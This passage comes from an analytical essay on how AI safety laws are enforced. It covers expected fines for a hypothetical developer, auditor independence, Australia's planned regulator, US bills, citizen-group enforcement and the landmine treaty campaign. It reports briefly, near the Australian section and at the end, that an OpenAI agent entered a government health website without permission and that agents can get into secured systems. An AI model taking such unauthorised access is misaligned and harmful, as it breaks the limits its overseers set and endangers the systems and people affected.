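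In an earlier example, waiting for outside tests cost Larch $10 million in sales. Larch would have to expect fifty violations of SB 53 before the fines outweighed that loss. The state laws therefore depend mostly on companies' concern for their reputations. That concern may be enough in some cases, because a court's finding that Larch broke its own safety rules would be harder to dismiss than a critic's accusation.

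Higher fines might not help, because they would give developers more reason to write "may consider" instead of "will". A legislature that wants heavy fines therefore also needs to write minimum requirements itself.

### Who checks, and who pays the checker

Illinois's SB 315 would require outside audits of frontier developers, which would make breaches easier to detect. If an audit raised the chance of catching a breach from 20% to 60%, the expected fine for one violation of a California-style law would triple, but only to $600,000. An audit's value also depends on whether the auditor reports what it finds.

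An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how much the accuracy of auditors' reports depends on who hires and pays the auditors. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories. The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them from a common fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories then polluted less.

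California's AB 1405, a 2025 bill, takes a milder approach. Auditors of AI systems would have to enrol with a state agency, which would publish a register and take reports of misconduct. Customers and officials could see who the auditors are, but a developer could still pick the most lenient one. The state could use the same register to assign auditors at random, as in Gujarat. An auditor only checks whether an AI company follows a rule. The rule itself can come from anyone, including the developer, a standards committee or a legislature.

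### Australia's plan for standards in law

Australia proposes that the state write the duties and enforce them. Its plan of 10 November 2026 followed a June incident in which an OpenAI agent got into a health department website. OpenAI told the government only in September. According to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, it is unclear whether the intrusion broke any Australian law.

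The six duties in the plan came from elected politicians. Piper Alderman traces each one to a letter that a parliamentary committee sent the prime minister in October. Companies will be able to comment when the government consults on the details. They would also write some of the content afterwards, since one duty is to maintain and publish a safety framework. But the new regulator would enforce the other five duties whatever the framework contained.

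Australia's AI Safety Institute would assess models independently, according to ACS's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government has also agreed to consider a new "failure to prevent" crime, which would apply when a company took no reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm. Nobody can yet calculate Larch's expected penalty in Australia, because the government hasn't said how large the fines would be.

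One open question is what happens to a company that reports its own mistake. The parliamentary committee wanted to limit how officials can use such a report against the company. Suppose Larch has an incident that carries a $50 million fine. If Larch hides the incident, the government has a one-in-five chance of finding out, and would then fine it another $100 million. Reporting costs Larch $50 million, while staying silent costs 0.2 × $150 million, or $30 million on average, so Larch stays silent.

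The government could fix this by cutting the fine for self-reported incidents to less than $30 million, or by raising the fine for concealment to more than $200 million. The lower fine is more likely to encourage early reports of small incidents, but it also reduces the penalty for carelessness. The November announcement didn't mention such protections, although the government accepted a separate recommendation to explore them.

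### Congress after the elections

Democrats won both chambers of the American Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes more than a dozen AI bills and proposals, several of which bear on safety:

- The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would require incident reports, independent audits and safety assessments. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
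- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.
- The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu is promoting, would require companies to be able to shut their systems down.
- Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would let people sue developers over harm from AI conduct that would be illegal if a person did it.

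Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the committee that handles much of this, wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to develop the standards. Its staff would then write the details, though the agency often consults industry.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. Most need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a Trump veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes the threat of a veto will lead to lighter rules. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, many of the proposals may not pass before the 2028 elections, partly because Democrats disagree among themselves about licences, liability and taxes.

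Republicans are divided too, so a compromise has some chance. In September, LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that two senior Republican senators were negotiating a safety bill with a Democrat. Legislators could also attach an AI measure to a bill that Trump needs, such as the annual defence bill.

The elections have probably made Congress less likely to override the state laws, and much less likely according to National Law Review. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a temporary ban on state AI rules (Lima-Strong, 2025, *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*).

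The new House majority can improve detection without passing a law. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours. Developers can ignore that request now, but from January the committees' chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. Congress still won't be able to fine a company for what the committees find.

### A campaign group beside the regulator

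So far a public authority has done most of the enforcing, but it may be short of staff or too friendly with the companies. Ian Ayres, an American economist and lawyer, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, proposed a remedy in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They thought regulators got the best results by starting with persuasion and moving to harsher penalties only if a company refused to cooperate. But years of friendly dealings also make it easier for a company to capture the regulator.

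Their answer was to bring in a public-interest group and give it three powers:

1. Access to all the information that the regulator has.
2. A seat at the table when the regulator negotiates with a company.
3. The same standing as the regulator to take the company to court.

The powers depend on one another, because the group needs the information to tell whether a settlement is weak and standing to do more than complain about it. If the group has all three powers, a company that wants a breach overlooked has to win over both the regulator and the group. If the regulator overlooks 30% of Larch's breaches and the group independently overlooks 20%, both will overlook only 6%.

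Companies could also capture the group, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for its role. A group that grew too close to the industry could then lose that role to a more critical group.

The EU has adopted parts of this. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), anyone can complain to the AI Office about suspected breaches within its exclusive remit, and whistleblowers have a confidential channel. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that people can also go to court themselves to enforce the Act's ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. But campaigners are not included in the Commission's negotiations with OpenAI over its safeguards, and the Act's confidentiality rules would make it hard for them to read OpenAI's answers. In California, only the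 attorney general can seek a fine under SB 53.

If the proposal were applied fully to frontier AI, an approved group could read incident reports and test results, attend those negotiations, and sue if the Commission accepted a poor settlement. METR already has much of the expertise, but it needs companies to invite it back, which a legal right of access would make unnecessary.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for AI than for most industries, because a test report could reveal how to defeat a model's safeguards or build a weapon. The group would need vetted staff and penalties for leaks, and it probably could not publish everything it learned. Somebody would also have to approve the group, and a minister might choose one that is unlikely to challenge anyone.

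An overzealous group could sue over every minor breach, and companies would then stop talking openly to the regulator. American water law partly addresses this problem. Since 1972 it has let citizens sue polluters, but they generally have to give 60 days' notice and can't sue if the government is already diligently prosecuting the same breach. A similar rule for AI would give the regulator the first chance to act and let the group sue if the regulator did nothing.

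### How campaigners got landmines banned

Ayres and Braithwaite's group enforces an existing rule. But outsiders who write their own rule, as in New Orleans, first need a state to adopt it. The campaign against landmines achieved this in five years. In 1992 six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Handicap International, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines to seek a complete ban on making, storing, trading and using mines that explode when a person steps on them.

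Governments were already discussing landmines in talks on conventional weapons, but they decided by consensus, so any country that wanted to keep its mines could block a ban. In 1996 those talks produced only tighter limits. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every willing government to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 and sign a full ban. Austria drafted the text. The campaign to ban landmines could speak in the negotiations but had no vote.

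At the final talks in Oslo, a two-thirds vote could settle any point the governments didn't agree on, so no single country had a veto. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew its proposals when it couldn't get them. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty. It requires its members to punish violations under their own law, so someone can go to prison for breaking a rule that campaigners had asked for. Campaigners also help detect violations by publishing a yearly report on which countries are complying.

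Several things helped the landmine treaty. The demand was simple and had no exceptions for diplomats to haggle over. Surgeons and mine-clearers could describe the injuries they had seen. Canada, Norway and others were willing to sponsor the treaty outside the usual forum. Mines were also cheap and of limited military use, so few companies had much to lose. Human Rights Watch approached 47 American companies it had linked to mine production, and 17, including Motorola, agreed to stop supplying parts. The manufacturers' consent was useful, but the treaty did not depend on it.

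The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left since 2025 out of fear of Russia. The treaty still binds the armies of most other countries, but an AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out the home governments of nearly every frontier developer. Frontier models are also worth far more to their makers than mines were. The landmine campaign is therefore a better guide to winning a narrow ban, such as one on AI control of nuclear weapons, than to winning detailed rules for the whole industry.

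### Which demands have reached a bill

Several demands of the 2025 and 2026 declarations now have counterparts in legislation:

| Demand | Closest legislation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced September 2026 |
| An off-switch for powerful systems | AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed |
| No AI that improves itself without human help | Human Control Over AI Act | Planned by Representative Ro Khanna |
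| Independent oversight | FRONTIER Act, through compulsory audits | Introduced June 2026 |
| No legal personhood for AI | Laws in Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) | In force before the declarations |

Some demands from declarations have been included in a bill, but there is no good evidence that a declaration has caused any of them to become law. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, the month before the Statement on Superintelligence appeared. In late November 2026, the EU was still trying to revive talks on a global agreement, so governments will almost certainly miss the end-of-2026 deadline in the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

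The bills also do not prove that the declarations worked. Google's request for an open-source exemption resembled the final AI Act, but that did not show that Google caused the exemption, and campaigners' claims of influence should meet the same standard. The sponsors may have been responding to the summer's break-ins, to the polls or to their own long-held views. A sponsor's early drafts, or correspondence between congressional staff and the signatories, would be better evidence.

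The Sanders and Casar bill shows how much a demand has to change before anyone can enforce it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* made the end of its ban depend partly on "strong public buy-in", which no inspector could measure. The bill instead ties the pause to the creation of a federal agency. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to get into secured systems without permission, which an investigator can test for and OpenAI's agents have already shown.
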